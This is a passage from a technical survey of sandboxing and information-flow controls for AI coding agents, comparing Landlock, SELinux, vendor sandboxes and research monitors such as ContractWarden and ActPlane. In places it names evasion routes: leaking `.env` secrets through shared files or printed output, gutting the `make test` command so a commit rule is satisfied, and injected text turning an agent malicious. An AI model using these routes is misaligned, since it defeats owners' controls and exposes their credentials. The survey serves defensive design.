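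Separate policies also help protect `.env`. The download step can use the network but can't read `.env`, and the test step can read `.env` but can't use the network. That leaves two ways for a password to leak. A test could copy it into `cache/`, where the next download step could read it, or print it to the model, which could then put it in a later command.

Wang and Zheng measured the costs on one ordinary laptop-class workstation:

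| Measurement | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | – | about 5 ms added |
| Redis (a database server), writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Small network exchange through the supervisor, median | 20 µs | 55 µs |

Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the trivial command. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and over 60 commands Sandlock would add about 0.3 seconds and Docker more than 15.

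The Redis result mainly supports the claim that fixed rules add little overhead. Wang and Zheng ran it with Sandlock's default static rules, so the supervisor had little to do. They don't report how long a build takes when the supervisor intercepts thousands of file operations, which would be a more demanding test for a coding agent. They also tested effectiveness on only ten cases of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and Sandlock enforced the policy correctly in all ten. Common tools, including `make`, `node` and `pytest`, ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

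### Undoing changes instead of forbidding them

Sandlock can make writes and removals reversible, which is another reason not to divide write access more finely. It uses copy-on-write storage, so when a sandboxed program changes a file, the supervisor redirects the change to a separate directory and leaves the original alone. When the program reads, the supervisor combines the two so that the result includes the program's own changes. At the end, the harness can commit the changes to the real folder, discard them, or keep them aside for inspection. An alternative version uses a dedicated filesystem, BranchFS, to do this without involving the supervisor in every file operation.

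If the agent deletes `src/main.py` and empties `run.log` on copy-on-write storage, both originals still exist, and the owner can discard the changes. The policy therefore doesn't have to distinguish deletion from editing, or truncation from appending, in advance.

For some requirements, checking the result can even be more precise than adding a finer action. A log has stayed append-only if its new contents begin with its old contents. A script can check this before committing the changes, and the check works whether the program appended a line or rewrote the whole file. A similar check solves the problem with `rename`. If `main.py` still exists at the end and its changes look right, it doesn't matter that an editor replaced the file in the process.

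This only works if something examines the changes before they become permanent. Asking the owner after every command would be tedious at dozens of commands a minute, and committing automatically gives up the protection. Waiting until the end of a task means fewer decisions, but aborting then discards the good work along with the bad. Someone also has to write the checks, so part of the policy's complexity moves from the list of actions into a script.

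Discarding file changes cannot undo a disclosure. If a test reads `.env` and sends a password to an outside server, the password stays on that server. Nor can it undo other effects outside the machine, such as deleting records in a remote database. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock captures effects on files but not on the network, and they suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the harness commits. That could work when the program doesn't need a response, but a package manager must receive one before it can make its next request, so it would wait forever.

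Copy-on-write storage is therefore a good substitute for finer-grained write and remove actions, at least where someone can check the result. A sandbox still needs rules about who may read a secret or where data may go.

### What deployed sandboxes offer

The sandboxes that companies now ship mostly follow the same pattern. OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, and Red Hat includes it as a developer preview in its OpenShift AI platform. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer set of controls for Codex that is still in beta.

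| | OpenShell | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | `read_only`, `read_write` | `read`, `write`, `deny` | Lists of paths to allow or deny for reading and for writing |
| Network at the start | No outside access | Off in the default mode | No domains allowed in advance |
| Network rules | Host, port, and the method and path of a web request | Domain | Domain |
| Main enforcement on Linux | Landlock, seccomp, network namespace | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | bubblewrap |

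None of the three has a separate file permission for removal. OpenAI defines `write` as permission to modify files, "including creating, renaming, and deleting files when the OS allows it". It also relies on this division in its own use of Codex, for which its published configuration permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, together with a managed list of network destinations.

OpenShell's network rules are more precise than its file rules. In Red Hat's example, an agent can read from a web service with a `GET` request but can't use `DELETE` on the same host. File rules are fixed once a sandbox exists, but the owner can change network rules while it runs. When OpenShell refuses a connection, it sends the agent a description of the missing rule, which the agent can propose to a developer for approval. This focus on the network makes sense if disclosures are harder to undo than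 file changes.

Bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code use on Linux, can enforce exceptions that Landlock's path rules can't. It gives a program its own view of the file tree, where a file can be read-only even if its directory is writable. Codex can therefore make a project folder writable but deny access to `.env` within it, and its more specific rules override broader ones.

Claude Code's defaults are less strict than one would expect from the argument for limiting reachable paths. Anthropic says the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once on, it limits writing to the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds, but it allows reading almost anywhere on the computer, including credential files. It also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a user who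 hides `.env` from the shell must hide it from those tools too.

Write access can also have effects outside the folder. OpenAI warns that other programs or users may later run the agent's scripts and build steps outside the sandbox. Both companies respond by protecting particular paths. Codex's standard workspace profile keeps the `.git` directory read-only. Claude Code leaves most of `.git` writable but protects the hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. It also protects shell startup files and its own settings. In the example project, an agent in Codex's sandbox would therefore need permission to leave it before committing, while an agent in Claude Code's sandbox could commit before the tests had run.

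One Claude Code feature comes close to what the owner wants for `.env`. It can show sandboxed programs a placeholder instead of a password or key, while a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. A program that sends the file elsewhere discloses only the placeholder. The feature needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt web traffic, and it helps only when the secret is meant to be used in requests that pass through the proxy. A test that uses a key from `.env` to decrypt a local file would receive the placeholder and fail.

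## The case for more actions: differences that a few actions erase

Path rules and copy-on-write storage do not meet all of the owner's wishes. Adding actions might meet more of them, but each new action makes policies longer and harder to check. A new action is worth adding if a legitimate task needs one operation without another and permitting both could do real harm.

### Eight differences and the tasks that depend on them

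| A few actions may merge | A task that needs only the first | Harm if the policy has to permit both |
|---|---|---|
| Appending and overwriting | A test run adds its result to `run.log` | The agent can erase the record of an earlier failure |
| Creating and modifying | The agent adds new tests | It can weaken the existing tests until they pass |
| Writing and truncating | A database updates records inside a large file | One call can empty the file |
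| Renaming, and copying then deleting | A log rotator renames `run.log` while the tests are still writing to it | The agent can also read the log or delete it outright |
| Removing a file and removing a directory | A clean build deletes old output files | A later program fails because a folder is missing |
| Reading metadata or a listing, and reading contents | `make` compares modification times | The agent can read the passwords in `.env` |
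| Changing contents and changing permissions | The agent edits a source file | It can make a private file readable to other users |
| Using a credential and seeing it | Git signs in to a server with a key | The agent can copy the key into a web request |

Append is the clearest case. The owner of a log relies on it to find out what happened, and the programs whose behaviour it records must be able to add to it.

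Linux can protect the log without a new action. On many filesystems, an administrator can mark a file as append-only. Programs can then open it for writing only in append mode, and they can't truncate, rename or delete it. This is what the owner wants for `run.log`, but the restriction applies to everyone, so the owner can't rotate the log either until an administrator removes the mark.

Landlock has separate rights for creating and modifying files, but they only partly separate the two actions. An owner can permit modification without creation by granting `WRITE_FILE` on a directory and withholding `MAKE_REG`. But to put text into a new file, a program has to open it for writing, which requires `WRITE_FILE`, and granting that right on the directory covers the existing files too. An owner therefore can't use these two rights on one folder to let an agent add tests without also letting it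 change the old ones. Findlay and colleagues' bpfbox avoids the problem with a temporary rule for each file that a program creates.

Separating truncation from writing adds little protection, because a program with write access can already destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

Renaming a file produces the same directory listing as copying it to the new name and deleting the original, but only the copy requires reading the file's contents. The difference also matters to running programs. If a test process has `run.log` open, it keeps writing to the same file after a rename. After a copy and deletion, it writes to a file that no longer has a name, and the lines it writes from then on are lost when it exits.

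Landlock treats moving a file differently from copying it. Salaün explains that when a move would give a file more access rights, Landlock returns the error `EXDEV`, which normally means that the source and destination are on different filesystems. The standard tool `mv` responds by copying the file and deleting the original. The copy succeeds only if the program may read the source, so a file that the agent can't read stays unreadable.

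Landlock also has separate rights for removing files and removing directories, but withholding only the directory right protects little. A program can remove a directory only when it is empty, so any files in it are already gone by then. An agent that has only the file right and tries to delete everything under `cache/` leaves behind a tree of empty folders, which helps if another program expects those folders to exist.

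`READ_FILE` and `READ_DIR` let an owner hide a file's contents while allowing the agent to list its name, or hide a listing while allowing access to files whose names the agent knows. Landlock doesn't control `stat`, which returns a file's metadata. That suits the example project, where the build has to check the age of files. It wouldn't suit a company whose file names contain customers' names, because `stat` also reveals whether a file with a given name exists.

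A program can change a file's metadata, including its permission bits and modification time. Landlock can't restrict `utime`, the call that sets modification times. `make` uses these times to decide what to rebuild, so a program running under the owner's account could cause a build to skip a changed source file without having write access to that file. An action for changing metadata would be useful even in a project with no secrets.

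### What an execute permission leaves open

`git status` lists changed files, and `git commit` records changes in the project's history. The kernel receives an `execve` call for each, with the same program path but different arguments. A Landlock path rule contains a path and a set of rights but no arguments, so the owner can permit both commands or neither.

Rules can include a command's arguments, as they do in Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane, but then the policy depends on each program's syntax. For example, Git accepts options before `commit`, so a rule can't rely on the word's position. Another program could also create a commit through a software library without starting Git. A rule about arguments is therefore a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but a weak barrier against a program trying to get round it.

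Interpreters make the problem larger because they need only read permission on a script to run it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes a way to apply an execute check to the script as well. The main aim is for `./script.sh`, where the kernel runs the file, and `sh script.sh`, where a shell reads it, to give the same result.

The method depends on cooperation between the interpreter and the kernel:

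1. The interpreter opens the script and receives a descriptor.
2. It calls `execveat` on that descriptor with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The kernel reports whether it would allow the file to run, but doesn't run it. Checking the descriptor rather than the path prevents another program from swapping the file in between.
3. The interpreter consults two settings of its own process, known as securebits, to decide whether it should obey a refusal.

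One of these bits restricts script files, and the other forbids commands that a user types or passes as an argument. A sandbox can set both bits before it starts the agent's programs, and should normally lock them too.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | The interpreter's expected behaviour | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything | The default |
| On | Off | Run a script file only if the kernel would execute it; allow commands | Partly restricted user sessions |
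| Off | On | Run all script files; refuse commands | Services whose scripts another mechanism verifies |
| On | On | Run only files that pass the check; refuse commands | System services that run only trusted scripts |

The kernel can't force an interpreter to make the check or enforce the result. An owner who relies on the check has to know that every interpreter the agent can start does both. The same applies to the dynamic linker, the program that loads shared libraries, since a library also contains code.

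Even with full cooperation, the method suits coding agents poorly. Many harnesses pass the model's command to `bash` as an argument, and an interpreter that obeys the second bit refuses commands passed that way. The first bit conflicts with a coding agent's need to edit a file and then run it to see whether the edit worked. The Linux kernel documentation says that only trusted code should be executable and suggests a "write xor execute" policy, under which no program can both change a file and run it. If the owner withholds execute on `src/`, the agent can't run the code it was asked to fix, but if the owner grants it, the check passes for whatever the agent has written.

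The method suits an agent with a fixed set of reviewed scripts, such as one that answers questions by running prepared reports, much better than it suits a coding agent. The owner of a coding agent gains more by limiting what new code can access once it runs.

### Rights that Landlock gained after its first version

Landlock's history offers some evidence about which distinctions developers find they need in practice. According to Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*, the first version appeared in Linux 5.13 with 13 rights for files and directories. These rights already separated reading from listing, creating from writing, and removing files from removing directories. Later versions added four more rights.

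| Right | Linux version | Before it existed |
|---|---|---|
| `REFER`, to move or link files between directories | 5.19 (2022) | Landlock always refused these operations |
| `TRUNCATE` | 6.2 (2023) | Landlock always allowed truncation |
| `IOCTL_DEV`, to control devices | 6.10 (2024) | Landlock always allowed device control |
| `RESOLVE_UNIX`, to connect to Unix sockets by path | 7.1 (2026) | Landlock always allowed these connections |

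Landlock was too strict before it added `REFER`. Salaün attributes the original ban on moving files between directories to simplicity and to the danger that a program could gain rights over a file by moving it.

The other three gaps made it too permissive. Programs control devices through `ioctl`, a system call that takes a command number, and each device driver defines its own commands. Some `ioctl` commands for terminals have traditionally let one process control others that share the terminal, although modern systems restrict these to administrators by default or through a setting. Before Linux 6.10, a Landlock policy couldn't block any `ioctl` command on a device that the program had opened.

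Landlock's newest right may matter most for an agent. Local services such as Docker's accept requests through Unix sockets, which have paths like ordinary files. Until Linux 7.1, Landlock couldn't refuse a connection to such a socket, even if the owner granted no rights on its path. Adding the right required a new LSM hook for this operation, which Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted with it.

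Each of the four additions covers an operation that policies previously couldn't control, and none splits an existing right in two, so the history supports complete coverage more than fine distinctions. The developers could have made `WRITE_FILE` cover truncation, but that would have broken their rule against making existing sandboxes stricter. A new right avoids this problem, even when most owners should grant it together with an old one, as with truncation.

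`IOCTL_DEV` is itself coarse because it covers all the commands that device drivers define, from reading a terminal's size to reprogramming hardware. A few common commands that don't reach the driver work without it. Salaün says Landlock may later offer finer control here. The documentation also says future versions will be able to restrict calls such as `stat` and `chmod`, but it doesn't announce an append right.

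### The argument for Append, Visible and NoExecute

Unlike Landlock, ClawLess, the security model for agents by Lu and colleagues, keeps its list of permissions short. It adds three to Read and Write, each for a problem that its designers expect with agents. They assume that an agent will eventually encounter text that turns it malicious, so they want rules that hold whatever the agent tries to do.

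Append follows directly from this assumption. An agent has to produce records and new files, but shouldn't be able to destroy old ones.

Visible addresses a problem specific to language models. When a model reads a key, the key becomes part of the text from which it generates its next output, and the model may repeat it in a message or a command. Yet the agent often needs the key to use an outside service. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, an agent should hold only Visible on a credential, so that it can refer to the file but can't read or change it.

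In the published mapping, Visible covers calls such as `stat`, which can't sign in to anything, so a trusted program outside the agent has to read the key and act on the agent's behalf. SSH has worked this way for decades. A helper process holds the user's private key and signs login requests, so the program that connects to the server never handles the key. Visible describes the agent's side of this arrangement well, but the protection also requires a helper for every service.

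The Visible permission also doesn't fit `.env`, because the project's tests have to read that file. The script sandbox can't have a permission that the agent lacks, so if the agent has only Visible on `.env`, the sandbox can't have Read. The tests would then fail at both trust levels, and only the trusted monitor could read the file. Lu and colleagues allow for extra trust levels and mention a protected hardware environment for managing credentials, so an owner could add a level for the tests. The test output would still need filtering before it reached the model.

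NoExecute is based on the observation that running a program differs from reading or writing a file. A program that starts another one gives its own access to code that someone else may have written. Lu and colleagues conclude that a more trusted environment should run fewer foreign programs. For coding agents, sending a downloaded script to the sandbox works better than banning it, because new code can still run while the owner limits what it can reach.

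But the inverted permission, NoExecute, makes policies easy to misread. To isolate the folder `/secure`, Lu and colleagues give the agent an empty set of permissions on everything inside it. This rules out reading and writing, but the empty set also lacks NoExecute, so by the model's definition nothing forbids running the files. Another of their rules gives the agent NoExecute on every entity, which contradicts both this empty set and the rule that a credential has only the Visible permission. Taken literally, this rule would also stop the agent from starting its own shell.

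They presumably mean that rule for external scripts. They also propose checking policies with a solver, a program that searches for contradictions between logical rules, and it should detect these conflicts. But the vocabulary has only five permissions, and the mistakes appear in its designers' own examples. People may misuse even a short list if one of its words works in the opposite direction from the rest.

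### SELinux at the far end of the scale

SELinux, a Linux security module, has a much longer list of permissions. It labels every process and file, and each rule grants processes with one label permissions over objects with another, for a class of object such as regular files or directories. In current kernels, all classes of file share about 25 permissions. Regular files have two more and directories have five more, for totals of about 27 and 30. Sockets, processes and other objects have their own permissions. Landlock, by comparison, has 17 rights for files and directories together.

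SELinux can express most of the differences in the table of eight:

| Difference | SELinux permissions |
|---|---|
| Append or overwrite | `append`, `write` |
| Create or modify | `create`, `write` |
| Truncate or write | `write` for both |
| Rename, copy or delete | `rename`, `read`, `unlink` |
| Remove a file or a directory | `unlink`, `rmdir` |
| Read metadata or contents | `getattr`, `read` |
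| Change permissions or contents | `setattr`, `write` |

In SELinux, a program that has opened a file in append mode needs the `write` permission to clear the append flag later. Truncating a file also needs `write`, so a program with only `append` can't empty `run.log`, and SELinux needs no separate permission for truncation to protect it. SELinux can also label new files differently from old ones, so that an agent may write to tests it has created but not to those already in the folder.

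For devices, a rule can be finer still and list the individual `ioctl` command numbers that a program may use, which Landlock rules cannot do.

Even this long list leaves two of the owner's problems unsolved. When a program renames one file over another, SELinux requires `unlink` permission on the file being replaced. `sed -i` saves files this way, so an agent that may use it to save `main.py` may also delete `main.py`. SELinux also has several permissions for running programs, including one that controls whether a program may run under its caller's label and another that controls which files may start a process with a particular label. An owner could use labels to let only Git write to the project's history. But no permission depends on a program's arguments, so `git status` and `git commit` get the same permissions.

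SELinux also has permissions that few project owners will need, such as `quotaon`, which concerns limits on disk use. Policy authors rarely list every permission by hand. The reference policy, from which many Linux distributions build their own, provides named groups such as `read_file_perms`, `append_file_perms` and `manage_file_perms`. These groups keep appending separate from general writing, which suggests that policy authors find the distinction useful in everyday work. The groups reduce typing, but writing a complete SELinux policy still takes considerable effort.

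### When a narrower path can replace a finer action

Defenders of a short list of actions can reply that an owner doesn't need an action for every difference if the files are in the right places. If the agent shouldn't modify old tests, the owner can keep them in a read-only folder and give the agent a second folder for new ones. Salaün similarly advises that, until Landlock can distinguish device-control commands, users should grant `IOCTL_DEV` only on the device files that need it.

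A path rule can separate `git status` from `git commit`. Git keeps a project's history in the `.git` directory, so if that directory is read-only, `git status` still works but `git commit` fails. OpenAI's Codex protects `.git` this way by default. Such a rule is also stronger than one that checks command arguments, because it applies to every program that tries to change the history.

It gets harder when the owner wants something in between, such as letting the agent stage changes with `git add`, which selects them for the next commit, but leaving the commit to the owner. Staging updates the file `.git/index`. Git writes the new version to a temporary file beside it, then renames that file over the old one. With Landlock, the agent therefore needs rights to create, write and remove files in `.git` itself. Those rights also apply to everything below `.git`, including the files that record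 commits. The owner can't move `index` elsewhere, because Git fixes the layout of `.git`.

Paths also can't separate two operations on the same file. An owner who wants to permit appending to `run.log` but not overwriting it needs a separate action, a file attribute, or a trusted program that does the writing. If the sandbox has no check for an operation, as with Unix sockets before Linux 7.1, even a policy that grants nothing on the path can't prevent it.

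The owner wants to refuse `git commit` until the tests have passed. Neither a narrower path nor a longer list of actions can enforce this, because the decision depends on what happened earlier. The program, arguments, files and operations can be identical before and after the tests pass.

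## The case for remembering what was read and run before

The owner's rule for `.env`, like the rule for commits, depends on earlier events. Breaking it does more damage, because nobody can undo a leak. The tests may read `.env`, and the build may connect to a package server, but no program should connect to an outside server after reading the passwords.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a "gate" that can only allow or deny access. In its example, an agent needs an API key (a password for programs) to upload a software image to a deployment server. The gate therefore has to let the agent read the key, and after that nothing limits where the agent sends it.

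### Why no list of single actions can express order

In the policies described so far, the set *G* of granted actions stays the same while a program runs. Such a policy permits a sequence of operations exactly when it permits each operation in it. Suppose the owner wants to let a program read `.env` or connect to a server, but not connect after reading `.env`. A fixed policy can't enforce this, because if it permits both operations, it permits them in either order. As with commits, finer actions don't help, because connecting is the same operation whether or not the program has read `.env`. Sandlock can give the tests and the download step different policies, but then someone has to know in advance which program will need which access.

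The check needs memory to refuse only the connection that follows the read. Its decision must depend on a state *s* as well as the operation, and each operation may change *s*. One bit is enough here. It starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the program reads `.env`, and the check refuses connections while the bit is 1.

Galletta's system, BPFence, compiles rules with this kind of memory into eBPF programs. In the main example, an attacker who has broken into a server reads a private SSH key, connects to port 22 on another machine and then starts a program. Many services do each of these things for good reasons, so only the whole sequence is suspicious. BPFence records that a process has read a key, and later that it has connected to port 22. If the process then tries to start a program, BPFence kills it. A seccomp filter can block all connections to port 22 or none. Tetragon, an eBPF security tool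 for servers, can also block operations, but its conditions cover only the current event.

BPFence rules can also set deadlines, such as requiring a program to close a file within 30 seconds of opening it. The compiler accepts such a rule only if it raises an alert, because there may be no operation to refuse when the deadline passes. Galletta proves that the monitor detects exactly the violations the rule defines, as long as it receives every relevant event. In tests, BPFence handled seven attack patterns as intended and didn't disturb seven similar but harmless programs. Seven harmless programs are too few to show how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

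The owner of a BPFence rule chooses whether it keeps a history for each process or for a larger group, such as a container. With per-process histories, a program could read the key and have a child process open the connection, so the compiler copies a process's history to its children. But if one process writes the key to a file and an unrelated process reads that file, the second process has no history of reading the key. A single history for the whole container would catch this, but then one test that reads `.env` would cut off the network for every program in the container. To follow the data more closely, a sandbox has to keep histories for files as well as processes.

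### How labels spread

A label records where data may have come from. ActPlane and ContractWarden store the labels of each process and file in a 64-bit number called a bit mask, where each bit stands for one source. The kernel combines two masks with the OR operation, which sets a bit in the result if it is set in either mask, so 01 OR 10 gives 11.

Cui and colleagues give the rules for ContractWarden as assignments. If *S*(*x*) is the mask of *x*, *P* and *Q* are processes, and *O* is a file or a pipe, then:

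- when *P* starts *Q*, *S*(*Q*) becomes *S*(*Q*) OR *S*(*P*)
- when *P* gets write access to *O*, *S*(*O*) becomes *S*(*O*) OR *S*(*P*)
- when *P* gets read access to *O*, *S*(*P*) becomes *S*(*P*) OR *S*(*O*)

A process keeps its mask when it switches to another program with `execve`. Labels never clear by themselves, because OR can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0.

The leak that Sandlock's separate policies still allowed illustrates these rules. A test process *P* copies a password from `.env` into `cache/out.txt`, and a download process *Q* later reads that file. In the table, the right-hand bit marks data from `.env` and the left-hand bit data from the network. The owner's rule prevents any process whose right-hand bit is 1 from opening a connection.

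| Event | Mask of *P* | Mask of `cache/out.txt` | Mask of *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* has downloaded a package | 00 | 00 | 10 |
| *P* reads `.env` | 01 | 00 | 10 |
| *P* writes `cache/out.txt` | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| *P* exits | – | 01 | 10 |
| *Q* reads `cache/out.txt` | – | 01 | 11 |
| *Q* tries to connect again | – | 01 | 11, so the kernel refuses |

*Q* got the label from *P* through the file, even though *Q* never opened `.env` and isn't a child of *P*, which had already exited.

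Labels on files can also connect events that happen hours apart. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script and schedules it with `cron`, a service that runs programs at set times. An hour later, `cron` starts the script, which connects to an attacker's machine. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and copies that label to the files the agent writes. When `cron` opens the script, the label shows which exchange the script came from. But AgentLoupe only records events, so it doesn't block the connection.

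Two programs can exchange data without a file on disk, so a monitor needs rules for those channels too. ContractWarden labels a pipe much as it labels a file. The kernel treats the two ends of a local socket connection as separate objects, so ContractWarden stores the sender's mask with the receiving end. The receiving program acquires that mask when it reads.

When a labelled child process exits, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) passes its label to the parent, so that a short-lived helper stays connected to the agent's wider history. ContractWarden, which comes from largely the same group, does not, probably because the two systems have different aims. Agent-Warden only tracks events, so an unnecessary label adds a doubtful line to a graph. In ContractWarden, the same label would cut off a shell's network access after any one of its commands had read `.env`.

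A label shows only that information may have reached an object. Information can also reach an object without leaving a label if it travels by a route that isn't monitored. ActPlane and ContractWarden both keep their labels in kernel memory, so a restart erases the labels but leaves the files.

### ContractWarden: three choices for each asset

ContractWarden asks the owner to choose `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress` for each declared file or directory, which Cui and colleagues call an asset. It uses labels to enforce `no_egress`. A process that reads a `no_egress` asset loses network access, and so does any process the label spreads to. In the example project, the owner would choose `no_egress` for `.env`.

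A language model may suggest the choices, but a person has to confirm every one. The program that installs the policy rejects a contract that omits an asset, lists one twice or includes one that the owner hasn't declared. It attaches the contract while the child process is still waiting to start, and it identifies that process by a kernel handle. Linux reuses process numbers, so a policy tied to a number could end up on the wrong process.

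ContractWarden checks network access when a program creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends data. A check at connection time alone would come too early if the program connected, then read `.env`, then sent data (the sequence *c*, *r*, send). When Cui and colleagues tested this case with an open connection, the program could send data before it read the protected file but not afterwards.

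They ran 19 such tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs met criteria set in advance. The criteria covered what the system calls returned and what happened to the files and connections, as well as what the monitor logged. Several tests repeated the sequence of *P* and *Q* with a file, a named pipe, an ordinary pipe and local sockets. Others checked that a label on one child didn't affect its sibling, and that the program didn't start after any of six kinds of failed setup.

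These are good results for a defined list of routes, but the developers drew up the list from their own threat model. Besides undeclared assets and attacks on the kernel, they exclude:

- information that passes indirectly, for instance through the choice a program makes after reading a secret
- some channels between processes, and some devices
- lists of approved destinations
- any way for a task to remove its own labels

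The lack of approved destinations is a problem for `.env` because tests usually need a password to log in somewhere. If a test reads the password of a remote database, ContractWarden refuses all connections, including the one to that database. It can't express the rule in the earlier example, where an API key may go only to the deployment server.

The harness also causes difficulty because it reads the tests' output through a pipe and needs the network to reach the model. If the monitor treats the harness like any other reader, the agent loses contact with its model as soon as a test that has read `.env` prints a line. Exempting the harness avoids this, but tests can then still leak a password by printing it, as under the two-grade policy. None of the 19 tests covers this arrangement.

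ContractWarden also has only 64 bits for marking tasks, one per task. Files that a task wrote may still carry its bit after it ends, so giving that bit to a new task could mix up the two. Cui and colleagues say safe reuse needs extra bookkeeping, which they haven't built yet.

### ActPlane: rules with "after" and "since"

ActPlane uses the same kind of labels but lets a rule name the source, the later operation and the response. A rule can `block` the operation, `kill` the process afterwards or `notify` the agent. `notify` lets the operation proceed, so it suits instructions such as regenerating code after a change. Every rule can include a reason, which the harness passes to the model.

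For the example project, one rule would label any process that reads `.env`, and another would block connections from labelled processes. A rule can also apply to only some endpoints, so an owner should be able to exempt an approved server. ContractWarden's contract doesn't allow such an exemption.

The owner's wish about commits needs memory of a different kind, since it depends on order and not on where data went. In ActPlane's rule language, it looks roughly like this:

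```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
  because "Run make test before committing."
```

The `after` condition becomes true when `make test` ends with exit code 0, which usually means success. A later write to `src/` makes it false again. An agent can therefore commit after a successful test, but if it edits `src/` again, it has to pass the test again before committing. Without `since`, one successful test would permit every later commit.

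The rule relies on `make test` being a real test. An agent that can edit the build file could replace the test command with one that does nothing and exits with 0. Like any rule that matches a command, the rule also misses other programs that can create a commit, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The rule for `.env` is harder to evade because it depends on which file a process read, not on the program's name.

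In ActPlane, an agent can add rules while it works, for example to restrict a helper agent, but it can't weaken the rules loaded before it started. ActPlane arranges processes in a hierarchy of domains, and each domain inherits all the rules of the domains above it. The kernel rejects a new rule that would change an inherited one. It also rejects a new label that would satisfy the `unless` part of an inherited rule, because otherwise an agent could declare that its own tests had passed.

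ActPlane can block operations before they happen only if `bpf` is on the kernel's list of active security modules. Its published loader includes a function that checks for this.

The test of 38 rules included the 114 violations described earlier and two compliant traces (records of an agent's actions) for each rule, for a total of 190 traces. Zheng and colleagues replayed each trace and then let the tested agent continue for up to five steps. They counted the outcome as correct if the agent ended up complying after a violation, or finished compliant work without a wrongful intervention.

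| System | Correct outcomes | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant traces handled correctly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| Model as judge of tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Tracking of information between tools | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

A system that never intervened would score 40% on this measure, because it would handle all 76 compliant traces correctly. The three tool-level checks and ActPlane without explanations score only a little higher. ActPlane without explanations detects about as many violations as the full version, but an agent that receives only an error number often fails to correct itself.

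Explanations also had a drawback. The full version mishandled 18 compliant traces, compared with one for the version without explanations. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to overly broad rules, but broad rules alone don't explain the difference between the two versions. Perhaps the agent abandons correct work when a mistaken refusal comes with a persuasive reason, but continues when it gets an unexplained error.

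After seeing the 28 failures, the agent that wrote the rules revised them once and fixed 26. This shows that the rules can be repaired after a failure, but not how the revised rules would handle new violations, because the same traces were used for the revision and the retest. When a second model replaced the first, ActPlane scored 77.4%.

ActPlane cut the number of unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28 in the test of 361 safety tasks, but this result supports the value of memory less directly. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote a policy based on the task description, and ActPlane loaded it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

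The task descriptions included instructions to do something with an unsafe side effect, so they often named the file or command that the policy had to forbid. The policy writer would not have this information if the instruction were hidden in a web page that the agent reads halfway through a task. A rule without memory could also enforce many of these policies, because they concerned a single dangerous operation, such as a change to a user account.

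Zheng and colleagues also tried ActPlane on 21 coding tasks, which they chose from a benchmark of 217 because each had at least one requirement the kernel could check. The agent with ActPlane scored 9.7 points higher on implementation and testing than an agent with no enforcement. The extra rules didn't stop the agent from doing its job, at least on these selected tasks.

### Why the measured overheads differ so much

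Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane slows work by 1.9% to 8.4%. Cui and colleagues measured far larger slowdowns for the same system:

| Measured by | Workload | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Replay of an agent's tool calls, 32 rules | 1.9% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Build of the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | The heaviest case, 100 rules | up to 8.4% | – |
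| Cui and colleagues | Three file tests, virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
| Cui and colleagues | Three file tests, physical machine | 137–179% | 36–62% |

The figures are compatible because they come from different workloads. If a monitor adds a small time *c* to each operation it checks, and a program that normally runs for time *T* makes *n* such operations, the overhead is *nc*/*T*. This is small for a compiler, which computes for a long time between file operations, and large for a program that does almost nothing except open and read files, as in Cui and colleagues' tests.

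ActPlane's own measurements of single calls fit this explanation. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 1.24 with one rule, so a program that only opened files would take about 114% longer. With 32 rules, each open took 6.3 microseconds longer, so a ten-second test run that opens 10,000 files would take 63 milliseconds longer, or 0.6%.

The same reasoning explains the difference between the two machines. Cui and colleagues note that a fixed amount of extra work is a larger share of the total on a faster machine. On each machine, ContractWarden was clearly faster than ActPlane, but it also offers a much simpler policy. It probably also helps that ContractWarden mostly recognises files by comparing the filesystem's ID numbers, while ActPlane looks up paths. In BPFence, working out a file's path took about 70% of the monitor's time per call, though BPFence reduced the number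 of requests a web server could answer by only 5.5%.

Most of ContractWarden's slowdown comes from following labels. In one of Cui and colleagues' file tests, loading the monitor slowed a program that it wasn't tracking by 14%. Tracking the program raised the slowdown to 34%, and adding rules about particular files made no further measurable difference. So remembering what a program has read and run slows it down even when the policy is nearly empty, and other programs on the machine slow down a little too.

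For a coding agent, the wait for the model, which Zheng and colleagues put at 2 to 10 seconds per turn, hides much of this overhead. They measured only runs in which no rule applied, and Cui and colleagues haven't measured ContractWarden on an agent's work or on a build, so any figure for its overhead in the example project is an estimate at best.

### When labels block useful work

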